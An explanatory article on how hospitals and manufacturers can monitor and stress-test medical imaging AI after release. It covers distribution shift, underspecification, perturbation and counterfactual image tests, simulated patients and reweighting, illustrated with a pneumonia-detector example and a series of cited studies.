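# Stress tests and simulation for monitoring medical AI after release

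## Why medical AI needs testing after release

Medical AI systems are programs that learn from past patients' data to do clinical work, such as finding disease in an image or estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. The manufacturer usually measures a system's accuracy on a fixed set of cases before sale. Hospitals then use the system for years while their patients, scanners and treatments change, and updates may change the software too. These changes can reduce accuracy without anyone noticing. To detect this, hospitals can monitor the system's results on routine patients. They or the manufacturer can also run stress tests, which use cases deliberately made harder than the original test cases or different from them, such as X-rays with added blur or a patient mix with more elderly people. Researchers ran most of the published stress tests before release or in retrospective studies. Repeating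 them for as long as a system is in use is still mostly a proposal.

### A pneumonia detector and a new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a system that reads chest X-rays and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. Radiologists look first at any X-ray that scores 0.5 or more. The hospital is about to replace its X-ray scanner, and its staff want to know whether the system will still work with the new one.

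To measure how well a system performs, hospital staff compare its output with labels, which are the correct answers for each case. For a system that looks for pneumonia on X-rays, a label might be the verdict of two senior radiologists who also know the patient's laboratory results. Suppose the hospital X-rays 1,000 patients in a month, and the labels show that 100 had pneumonia. If the system flagged 90 of those 100, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 90%. If it left 810 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, is also 90%. Calibration is how closely the system's predicted probabilities match observed rates. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of patients given a prediction of 0.8 have the disease (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*).

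Raising the threshold above 0.5 lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Researchers therefore often report a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if the new scanner's sharper images added 0.1 to every score. But more healthy patients would cross the threshold, and the scores would lose their calibration.

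Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated a scanner replacement in breast screening. They gave a cancer detector mammograms from one scanner, then gradually switched to mammograms from another. The detector kept its AUC on new scanners, but the balance between its sensitivity and specificity changed. On one unfamiliar make of scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295 at the old threshold and rose to 0.651 after the researchers realigned the scores. When they simulated a software update that sharpened the images, the balance shifted immediately.

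Something similar has since happened in working clinics. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system in the background at two London screening services, without affecting care. They had set its threshold for the 2023 trial using data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the system was marking for recall (a return visit for further tests) 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data. After the team reset the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' rates.

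The older data had contained a possible sign of trouble. The system recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner, compared with 6.3% on the older model. These were different women, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or validate a system and the cases it now processes. Guan and colleagues classify these shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, X is the input (the X-ray), Y is the label (pneumonia or not), and P is how often each occurs.

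A new scanner changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), because the same lungs now produce different pixel values. P(Y | X), the chance of pneumonia given what the image shows, stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift, and a younger group of patients could also cause it.

Label shift is a change in how common a disease is, P(Y), while the way X-rays look with and without the disease, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose pneumonia falls from 10% of the hospital's X-rayed patients in winter to 2% in summer, while sensitivity and specificity both stay at 90%. Of 1,000 summer patients, the system flags 18 of the 20 with pneumonia and 98 of the 980 without it. About 16% of its flags are now correct (18 of 116), down from half in winter (90 of 180). Calibration also suffers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia at every score are multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to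 the old, (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18. A score of 0.5, which used to mean an even chance of pneumonia, now means a chance of about 16%.

A model may also underestimate risk. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis being used in a hospital where 20% do. They also describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable but their calibration got worse.

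Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between the input and the correct answer. Suppose new guidelines tell doctors to count a certain faint shadow as pneumonia only if a laboratory test is positive. Some of the system's answers are now wrong, but no statistic computed from the X-rays and scores alone would reveal this, because neither has changed.

These categories can overlap. A hospital may install a new scanner in the same week that it opens a ward for sicker patients, which changes both the inputs and the frequency of disease.

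### Why a good validation score is not enough

Choosing the candidate model that did best in validation may not avoid the problem, because the training procedure may be underspecified. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea in its present form. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may rely on different features of the image, but their validation scores don't reveal the difference, so which one the manufacturer ends up with is partly a matter of luck.

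Shortcuts were already a known cause of failure. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, a skin cancer model may learn to look for ink. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 article, describes a well-known study in which pneumonia classifiers transferred poorly between institutions, largely because of subtle artefacts in the datasets. A shortcut that works on the training data should mislead every model trained on those data in much the same way, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that identically trained models can also fail differently from one another.

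Their test on retinal photographs is the closest to the scanner case. They trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They then tested the models on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the small size of the new-camera sample (287, against 3,712) would not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration curves on all four camera types in the training data but clearly different curves on the new one.

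In a parallel experiment with ten skin-condition models, accuracy within one skin type varied between models by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), though the researchers call that result exploratory. The effect was starker with ordinary photographs. Across 50 retrainings of one standard image classifier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on normal images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A model's accuracy on normal images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

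Underspecification remains a problem after approval because each time a manufacturer retrains a system, it draws a new model from the set of equally good ones. A stress test that version 1 passed is therefore weak evidence about version 2. Underspecification is still the reason for stress tests in 2026. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers and hospitals should assess robustness before and during a system's introduction into care, rather than infer it from internal validation.

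### Watching live cases and testing possible ones

A live monitor tracks a statistic on routine clinical cases and raises an alarm when the statistic leaves its expected range. When labels are available, the statistic can be accuracy. In the notation of Guan and colleagues, the alarm sounds when m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ, meaning the performance m of model f on the current period's cases is more than a margin δ below its performance in validation. Without labels, staff can still check whether the distribution of the model's scores has changed.

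*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study at two NHS trusts, used past cases to imitate live use of two commercial chest X-ray products. It tracked the images, the software's scores and the agreement between software and humans. Agreement held steady at one trust and rose at the other, but a rise does not by itself show whether the software has become more accurate.

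The main obstacle to monitoring medical AI after release is getting labels, the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that labels often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. A pneumonia that both the system and the doctor missed may leave no trace in the records. For systems that clear normal X-rays without a human reader, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the cleared images.

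Even with perfect labels, cases accumulate slowly. If the example hospital has 100 pneumonia cases a month and a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured monthly figure will vary between about 84% and 96% by chance alone, so a real drop to 85% could pass unnoticed for months. Breast screening is even harder to monitor. Kelly and colleagues had 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women and found that large weekly swings made drift difficult to spot.

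A model's success can also distort measurements of its performance. El Arab and colleagues describe work in which a useful model appeared to get worse because doctors acted on its warnings and so changed the outcomes it had predicted.

A live monitor shows what has already happened to real patients, while a stress test estimates what would happen under a future change. Before the new scanner arrives, the manufacturer could take a reference set, a fixed collection of labelled cases for repeated testing, and alter the X-rays to resemble the new scanner's output. It could sharpen them or use counterfactual images, which are generated versions of real patients' images as another scanner might have shown them. The patients and labels stay the same, so any change in the scores must come from the change in the images. This removes the doubt in the mammography comparison, where the scanners imaged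 different women, but the altered images may not look like what the new scanner produces.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, which differ in what the tester compares. The hospital could measure sensitivity separately for groups of patients, such as those X-rayed in bed. It could measure average performance on a set of images that differs from the training data, such as images from the new type of scanner. Or it could compare two versions of each X-ray to check whether the score changes when it should not.

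A hospital can use simulation to test changes that it cannot reproduce by altering an image, such as an outbreak or a staffing shortage that its records do not contain. Simulation means producing artificial images, patients or hospital workflows on which a system can run. Robustness is how little a system's performance changes under a stated change in its inputs or patients. Robustness analysis measures performance across a set C of changes that the hospital considers plausible, such as any amount of blur up to a fixed level. If M(f, c) is the performance of system f under change c, the analysis maps M over C and reports its lowest value, min M(f, c) for c in C. The result depends heavily on which changes the analyst includes in C, since too narrow a set makes a system look more robust than it is, and too wide a set makes every system fail.

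These steps form a cycle. The hospital or manufacturer chooses a plausible change, such as the new scanner, and runs the system on cases that imitate it. Staff compare the result with a limit set beforehand, for example a sensitivity of at least 85%. If the system falls short, they can reset the threshold, ask for retraining, keep the system off the new scanner or withdraw it. Once the scanner is in use, they check against live data how realistic the imitation was, then run the test again with better images or a new change, within whatever plan the regulator has agreed. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes a similar loop for live monitoring. A fall in AUC of more than 5%, or a deviation of more than 20% in calibration slope, would trigger a review in which people decide whether to carry on, recalibrate or go back to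 an earlier version, and then record what they did. These limits are suggestions, which Al-Horani and Tadesse tell institutions to adjust to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

### How much checking happens now

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. There is little public evidence about how these devices affect patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 1,357 devices on the list up to 5 December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial, and for 3 of those devices, the trial evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Of the 1,059 radiology devices,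 3 had a registered trial of any kind.

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so their count would miss any that the summaries left out. They also note that the FDA receives safety reports that it does not publish. A device can be accurate without a trial of patient outcomes, but a hospital that wants to know whether a system has got worse has little published evidence of how much it helped patients to begin with.

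Plans for monitoring devices after release also seem uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a post-deployment surveillance plan. That review was based on public approval documents, so the true share may be higher.

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development, and kept 18 of 1,214 records. Only some of the 18 followed a system in live use. The others were silent trials, studies of monitoring methods, robustness tests done before release, or accounts of how hospitals organise oversight. The live evidence came mainly from radiology and from high-income countries. The search left out regulators' databases and vendors' documents, so companies may be doing more than they publish. None of the 18 was a prospective interventional trial, so they offer no experimental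 evidence that any one way of monitoring protects patients better than another.

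## Testing with altered and generated images

The simplest way to make test images for the example hospital's pneumonia detector is to blur old X-rays or change their contrast. A second AI system can also redraw each X-ray as the new scanner might have recorded it. A more laborious method is to build virtual patients in software and image them with a simulated scanner. With all of these methods, much of the work is checking that the images resemble the ones the detector will receive.

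### Blur, contrast and rotation

A perturbation is a controlled alteration of an input. Common ones for images are blur, rotation, and changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness. The tester applies a perturbation to every image in the test set but keeps the labels, since a blurred X-ray of a patient with pneumonia still shows a patient with pneumonia. The result is a difference,

Δ = M(altered images) − M(original images),

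where M is a measure of performance such as sensitivity or AUC. If the detector finds 90 of 100 pneumonias on the original X-rays and 84 on the blurred ones, Δ is −6 percentage points.

The tester has to decide how strong the blur should be. Weak blur may not change the score at all. Very strong blur produces images that no working scanner would, and a detector that fails on those may still work well enough in practice. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed strength for each perturbation: a factor of 1.7 for contrast, 1.5 for brightness and 2.5 for sharpness, and a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. These are stronger than the changes developers typically make to vary their training images. A model trained on mildly blurred images may pass a mild blur test and still fail on a new scanner.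 The researchers caution that the best strength probably differs between perturbations, datasets and models. Testing several strengths at least shows where performance starts to fall.

Δ can also hide changes in individual patients' results. If blur makes the detector miss six pneumonias it had found and find six it had missed, sensitivity stays the same, even though 12 patients' results have changed.

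Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) reported an early medical stress test in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*. They trained classifiers to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and these matched or outperformed dermatologists on test photographs. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. These alterations led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, but a small change can alter the classification when the prediction is close to the threshold. The classifiers were sensitive to these alterations even though the training images had included the same kinds.

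One of the datasets consisted of photographs that a veterans' hospital had sent for remote diagnosis. The artificial changes made the classifier's answers inconsistent for 16 of the 101 lesions (16%). Clinic staff had photographed 79 of the lesions more than once in the same visit, for example from different angles, and the classifier's answers were inconsistent for 24 of these (30%). The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different numbers of lesions, but it suggests that the simple artificial changes understated how much ordinary photographs vary. The classifier's accuracy on this dataset was 77.2%, although the researchers had expected 90.7% based on calibration with other images.

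Young and colleagues tested research models, mostly on older white patients, so their percentages do not apply to products now on sale. But differences between cameras are still a concern. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* gives the example of smartphone photographs of skin lesions, in which lighting, resolution, background and viewing distance all vary together. A blur or contrast test does not reproduce this variation, because it changes one property at a time, by the same amount in every image.

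### Showing the same patient on another scanner

To make counterfactual images, the tester does not choose a blur strength by hand but has a generative model learn from examples how images from two scanners differ. For a chest X-ray, the method of Stammel and colleagues works like this:

1. Train the generative model on many X-rays, along with a record of which scanner took each one and whether the patient was male or female. This step needs no disease labels.
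2. Take an X-ray x from scanner A. The model infers its latent variables z, a set of numbers that describe what scanner and sex do not account for, such as the shape of this patient's ribs and heart.
3. Change the scanner setting from A to B, and leave the sex and z as they were.
4. Decode z with the new setting to produce a new image, x̂.
5. Run the pneumonia detector on x̂ and score its answer against the patient's original label.

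Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into latent variables and rebuild the images from those variables. It is part of a causal model, in which the researchers specified in advance which factors influence which. They assumed that scanner and sex each affect the image but not each other.

To test whether such images predict real changes in performance, the researchers used two public collections. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using PadChest, which has more than 160,000 chest X-rays. They used more than 290,000 mammograms from EMBED for classifying breast density into four categories, which is easier to label than cancer. They trained each of three network architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) three times from different random starting values.

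Each chest classifier was trained on X-rays from only one manufacturer's scanners, Philips or IDC, or from only one sex. The researchers measured how its performance changed on real X-rays from the other manufacturer or sex, choosing patients so that the share with pneumonia and the mix of ages matched the original test set. They then converted X-rays from the manufacturer or sex used in training into counterfactual images of the other, measured the change in performance on those, and compared the two changes. They measured performance on chest X-rays by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks patients with pneumonia above the rest, and on mammograms by AUC.

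The table shows how closely the changes on artificial images tracked the real changes. Pearson's r is 1 when plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line. Kendall's τ is 1 when the results fall in the same order on both.

| Change | Counterfactual images | Best simple perturbation | Direction right (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | r = 0.93, τ = 0.49 | r = 0.30, τ = 0.13 | 100% |
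| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | r = 0.85, τ = 0.70 | r about 0.47, τ at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex together, chest X-ray | r = 0.95, τ = 0.83 | r = 0.44, τ = 0.43 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammogram | r = 0.69, τ = 0.53 | weaker | 96% |

Classifiers trained on IDC images performed worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images performed better on IDC images. The counterfactual images reproduced both effects. The simple perturbations underestimated the decline and did not reproduce the improvement. On Philips images, the counterfactual estimate of average precision was off by 0.017, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple perturbations. On IDC images, it was off by 0.032, about the same as for blur (0.031).

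Changing the sex had smaller and less regular effects. No method was consistent when the real test patients were women, although the counterfactual estimates had the smallest average error for both sexes. When scanner and sex changed together, the counterfactual estimates had the smallest error in all four combinations.

The mammography result is weaker. The researchers trained classifiers on one scanner model and tested them on three others. Estimates from counterfactual images usually indicated that performance would fall but understated by how much, especially for the Senograph 2000D. This is the more dangerous direction of error, because a hospital that relied on such an estimate could approve a system that then fell below its limit. The average error for the Senograph 2000D was 0.031 in AUC, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple change in grey levels. On a second scanner, the counterfactual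 estimate was slightly worse than the best simple perturbations, and on the third it was clearly better.

### How far to trust the 0.93

The correlation of 0.93 is based on 18 results from only two scanner changes, with nine classifiers tested on each. One change raised performance and the other lowered it, so a test that could only tell the two changes apart would still produce a high correlation.

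Kendall's τ helps to show how much more the test achieved. It is the number of pairs of results that the stress test puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Eighteen results make 153 pairs, and 81 of these compare a result for one scanner change with a result for the other. Getting those 81 right and guessing the rest would give a τ of about 0.53, and the reported value is 0.49. So if all nine classifiers improved on IDC images and all nine got worse on Philips images, as the averages suggest, the test identified the harmful scanner change but could not identify which classifiers would decline most from it. That would make it a poor way to choose between retrained versions of a system, which is where underspecification causes trouble.

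In the other chest experiments, the reported τ is higher than perfect separation of the groups and guessing within them would give. For sex, that would again give 0.53, and the reported τ is 0.70. For the combined changes, which involve four groups, it would give 0.77, and the reported τ is 0.83. In those experiments, the counterfactual images must also have ranked some of the classifiers within a group correctly.

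Stammel and colleagues give no p-values because their results share architectures, training procedures and test patients, and so are not independent. The real changes are also uncertain, because the matched test sets contained only 153 patients with pneumonia imaged on IDC scanners and 121 on Philips scanners. The simple perturbations might have done better at other strengths.

The generator was also trained on images from the target scanners, though not on images of the test patients, so it could not have predicted the effect of a scanner that was not in its training data. The assumed causal model may also be wrong for a given hospital. If staff use one scanner mainly for bedridden patients, the generator could treat signs of being bedridden as part of that scanner's appearance and add them to everyone's X-ray. The researchers similarly warn that changing a patient's sex in an image may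 also change features that are only correlated with sex in the data, such as how staff took the image. They list having radiologists judge the images as future work.

### What a hospital could do after changing its scanner

Stammel and colleagues propose their method for use before a system enters clinical care. They did not test it after that point, so the following example of how a hospital might then use it is an inference.

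Suppose the new scanner has been running for some weeks, and the hospital has many X-rays from it but few labels for them. The hospital also has a reference set of 2,000 labelled X-rays from the old scanner, including 200 with pneumonia. The manufacturer trains a generator on unlabelled images from both scanners, then uses it to make the 2,000 old X-rays look as if they came from the new one. Radiologists check whether they can tell the converted X-rays from real new ones, and whether the conversion removed or added signs of disease.

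On the original images, the detector flagged 180 of the 200 patients with pneumonia. On the converted images, it missed 18 of those 180 but caught 4 it had missed before, for a total of 166. Sensitivity fell from 90% to 83%, below the hospital's minimum of 85%. Because both tests used the same patients, chance affects only the 22 whose result changed. The 95% interval for the fall is about 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. Using two separate groups of 200 patients would widen the interval to about 7 points either side. Collecting 200 new pneumonia cases would also take the hospital two months, plus the wait for labels.

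The interval covers chance variation between patients but not errors from the generator, which could be larger. Since the mammography experiments underestimated some falls, staff should take a bad result more seriously than a good one. After a bad result, they could ask radiologists to label a batch of new X-rays straight away, and reset the threshold once those labels confirm the problem. After a good result, they would still need to check some labelled cases from the new scanner.

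Training the generator may be the hardest part. Published generators were trained on very large collections, while the example hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month. A manufacturer whose other customers already use the new scanner could pool their images, and might then be able to run the test before the hospital's scanner arrives. It would also have to make sure the two scanners served similar patients, or record the differences so the generator could account for them.

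### Editing disease and devices

Scanner counterfactuals change the look of the whole image. To test whether a detector relies on the wrong part of an image, a tester may need to change one part and keep the rest. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this with a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. The model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step, guided by a text description.

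One of their tests concerned pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a detector may learn to look for the drain. Checking for this requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, and the real test set contained only 16. Ordinary editing with a diffusion model does not solve this shortage, because the model has learned from similar images and tends to remove the drain along with the disease.

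RadEdit avoids this with two masks. The software works out the noise that would lead back to the patient's own X-ray, so that the edit starts from that image. It then removes the noise step by step, guided by a description of a normal chest. An edit mask marks the pneumothorax, where the description applies. A keep mask marks the drain, which the software restores to its original state after every step. The model can make small adjustments outside both masks so that no visible seam remains.

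This produced 628 X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax. A detector with 93.3% accuracy on the normal test set was right on only 17.9% of them. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a COVID-19 detector on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. It was 99.1% accurate on the normal test set. They then edited the signs of COVID-19 out of 2,774 images from the first source. The detector correctly called only 5.5% of these negative, because it had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

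Poor editing could also have caused these falls, so the researchers ran a control. They trained better detectors, designed to rely less on the misleading features, and tested them on the same edited images. The better COVID-19 detector scored 74.4% on the normal test set and 76.0% on the edited images, which suggests that the editing had done little harm. The better pneumothorax detector fell from 93.7% to 81.7%. Pérez-García and colleagues conclude that it still relied on drains to some extent. Traces of pneumothorax left by the editing would also have lowered the score, because the researchers had relabelled these patients as healthy. This problem does not arise in the same way with a scanner counterfactual, since the patient keeps the original label.

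A further experiment shows that test results can depend heavily on the editing tool. The team used two tools to add signs of fluid to images of healthy lungs, then tested how well a model traced the lungs' outline. The model's overlap with the correct outline was 95.5 out of 100 on the original images and 93.9 on images edited with RadEdit. It fell to 80.1 on images edited with an adapted version of an earlier tool, LANCE, because that tool had shifted the edges of the lungs. A tester with only the earlier tool would have mistakenly blamed the model for the 15-point drop.

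The team also used a separate model, trained on chest X-rays and their reports, to score how well the change in each image matched the change in its description. They automatically dropped every image that scored below 0.2, and they note that the scoring model may have biases. They also had to guess each weakness before they could test for it. Earlier researchers had found the chest drain and COVID-19 problems in real images, so the edited images reproduced known failures. The edited images have not been shown to predict how far a model's performance would fall in a working hospital.

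### Virtual patients and simulated scanners

Image generators learn from existing images and can repeat their gaps and biases, whereas physics-based simulation starts from anatomy. *Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) describes virtual imaging trials, in which digital patients replace real ones and a physics simulation replaces the scanner. The programmers place the disease in the digital patients, so they know exactly where it is and don't need a radiologist to label it.

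Researchers at the FDA have built a system for simulating mammograms. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) generated 1,200 digital breasts made of fat, glands and other tissue, 300 for each of four levels of density. They inserted a tumour into half of them and compressed each breast in software, as a mammography machine would. A Monte Carlo program then simulated X-ray photons passing through the tissue to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine. The team varied the size and density of the tumours, and the radiation dose from 20% to 100% of the recommended level. It would be unethical to make this comparison by exposing the same woman to X-rays repeatedly.

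AI models found large, dense tumours more easily than small, faint ones, and usually did worst in dense breasts. Both results agree with clinical experience. Changing the dose made little difference. The team also trained a model on 410 real mammograms and tested it on the simulated ones. Its AUC was lower overall but followed similar trends. This makes the simulation more useful for comparing a system's performance across conditions, such as different breast densities, than for estimating its actual sensitivity.

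The simulation is slow. Imaging one breast took between 3 and 13 minutes, and inserting a tumour took up to 7 more. Generating the full dataset took about two weeks, even with many processors running in parallel.

The FDA team has since extended the method to tomosynthesis, which builds a partly three-dimensional picture of the breast. *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) provides 9,000 synthetic cases, half with a tumour, each as an ordinary mammogram and a matching tomosynthesis scan. Detection again got worse with smaller or fainter tumours and denser breasts. The simulated images still look different from clinical ones, and the researchers attribute much of the gap to manufacturers' image-processing software, which is secret. This is a serious drawback for testing after release, because a simulator that leaves out the manufacturer's processing cannot reproduce an update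 to it, such as the sharpening that disrupted the breast-screening detector in the earlier simulation.

Other teams use virtual patients to compare scanners or settings. *XCAT-3.0* (2024) describes DukeSim, which simulates CT scanners with different designs and image-reconstruction software. In *Development and in silico imaging trial evaluation* (2025), researchers tested an AI method for a type of nuclear-medicine scan on 197 virtual patients, each imaged on two simulated scanners. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) reports a trial of an AI method that speeds up MRI. The trial scanned the same virtual patients at many speeds, which would be impractical with real people. All of these trials evaluated a technology under controlled conditions, and none monitored a product in a hospital.

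A generative model can also create images of whole patients without simulating any physics. In *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a model that produces full-body CT scans of people of a given sex, age, height and weight. They also deliberately trained a second model, which estimates body fat, on biased data so that it relied too much on body size. Its average error was 1.20 percentage points on patients like those in its training data, but 3.66 on real patients with a different relation between size and fat, above the 3 points the researchers treat as significant.

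They then tried to predict this rise without using the second group's scans. Giving more weight to the original patients who most resembled the new group produced an estimate of only 1.31. Generated patients with the new group's sex, age, height and weight produced an average error above 3, which would have been a correct warning. The detailed pattern of errors matched only after the researchers removed generated patients whose body composition did not fit the group, which a hospital could not do from age, sex, height and weight alone. Killeen and colleagues add that the generator must be trained on similar patients, and suggest that a regulator or a group of institutions could maintain a generator for many manufacturers to use.

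### Checking whether the images are realistic

Testers often begin by comparing the statistics of real and synthetic images. Sizikova and colleagues compared five features of the pixel values in their simulated mammograms, including the average and spread of brightness, with those in real mammograms and found reasonable agreement. Killeen and colleagues also checked the anatomy. Organ sizes in their generated patients correlated closely with those in real patients (0.91), and 98 of 100 images showed the anatomy of the requested sex.

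The Fréchet distance is a widely used statistic for comparing two sets of images. A neural network extracts features from each set, and the distance is small if the features have similar averages and vary in similar ways. A set can score well and still include images of impossible organs, so FDA researchers have developed a broader set of checks called ScoreCard. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) use it in *Beyond Fidelity* to assess how closely synthetic images match real ones, how much of the real variety they cover, how often they break anatomical rules, and how complete and well documented the accompanying data are.

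They applied it to two sets of synthetic mammograms, using American patients for comparison. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, images from a generator trained on Swedish women scored 0.76 for coverage, and images from one trained on Vietnamese women scored 0.41. The two generators also used different methods, so the training population may not fully explain the gap.

Simulated head CT scans did far worse when Kahaki and colleagues compared 1,000 contrast-enhanced scans made by physics simulation with 1,800 real ones. The distributions of average brightness had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. Although the physics was accurate, the simulated scans varied much less than the real ones. All the virtual patients were variations on a single digital head, while the real scans came from five manufacturers' scanners and had slices from less than half a millimetre to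 more than 10 millimetres thick.

ScoreCard has no pass mark because how much a difference matters depends on what the images are for. A narrow set of simulated scans might be adequate for comparing two scanner settings but useless for estimating accuracy across a population. The FDA team is still studying how ScoreCard's scores relate to how well AI models perform on the images.

*Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (Tushar and Rubin, 2026) tested whether five vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, ranked in the same order on synthetic lung scans as on real ones. The models examined the scans for nodules (small growths that may be cancer). If the rankings matched, a hospital without labels could use synthetic scans to choose between the models. The study used 26,085 real slices and 85,021 synthetic ones, made by placing copies of real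 nodules into patients' scans and redrawing the result with a generative model.

Model rankings on synthetic and real scans agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98) when the question was whether a nodule was present or how large it was. When the question was which lobe of the lung contained the nodule, the correlation was 0.80, and the best model on synthetic scans was never the best on real ones. All three questions used the same synthetic scans, whose Fréchet distance from real scans was within the range found between real datasets. This overall realism score therefore did not show that the scans were unsuitable for the lobe question.

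The researchers traced the difference by placing the same nodule in two different scans. The models' accuracy in judging presence and size depended mostly on the nodule, which was a close copy of a real one, while their accuracy in identifying the lobe depended more on the surrounding scan.

Even the 0.98 should be interpreted with some care. In three of the four versions of the presence question, the researchers drew a box or outline around the nodule if there was one and added no marker otherwise, so a model could do well by answering yes whenever a marker appeared. Without markers, the best model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The synthetic nodules also came from the datasets that supplied the real test scans. When Tushar and Rubin removed this overlap, one dataset at a time, the best model on synthetic scans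 was still the best on real ones in 26 of 28 comparisons for presence, 19 of 28 for size and none for lobe.

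## Finding the patient mix that would hurt performance most

A hospital can test how a change in its patients would affect an AI system without making new images. Staff take a reference set of labeled cases and count some patients more than others so that the set resembles a different patient mix. This is called reweighting, and it takes little computation because the system has already scored every case. Instead of guessing which patient mix might cause trouble, staff can also have a computer search for the mix on which the system would do worst. The studies described below did this with past records or simulated data, not with a product in live use.

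### Reweighting for a change in prevalence

The simplest case is the summer fall in pneumonia described earlier, which cut the share of correct flags from half to about 16% with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. To reproduce it from winter cases, staff count each pneumonia patient as 0.2 of a patient (2% ÷ 10%) and every other patient as about 1.09 (98% ÷ 90%). For any prevalence π,

share of flags that are correct = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)),

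where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. If summer cases are also milder, sensitivity will change too, and the true figure will differ.

If patient group k has an error rate R_k and its share of patients changes from p_k to q_k, the overall error rate changes by the sum of (q_k − p_k) × R_k over all groups. As *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) explains, the effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the growing groups are the ones with more errors. If every group has the same error rate, even a large change in the patient mix leaves the overall error rate unchanged.

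### The worst quarter of patients

Suppose the pneumonia detector has a sensitivity of 92% in patients who stand for their X-ray and 70% in patients X-rayed in bed. If 90% of pneumonia patients stand, overall sensitivity is 89.8%. If all of them were X-rayed in bed, it would fall to 70%, but such an extreme mix may never occur at a hospital. Analysts therefore consider only subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the current patients.

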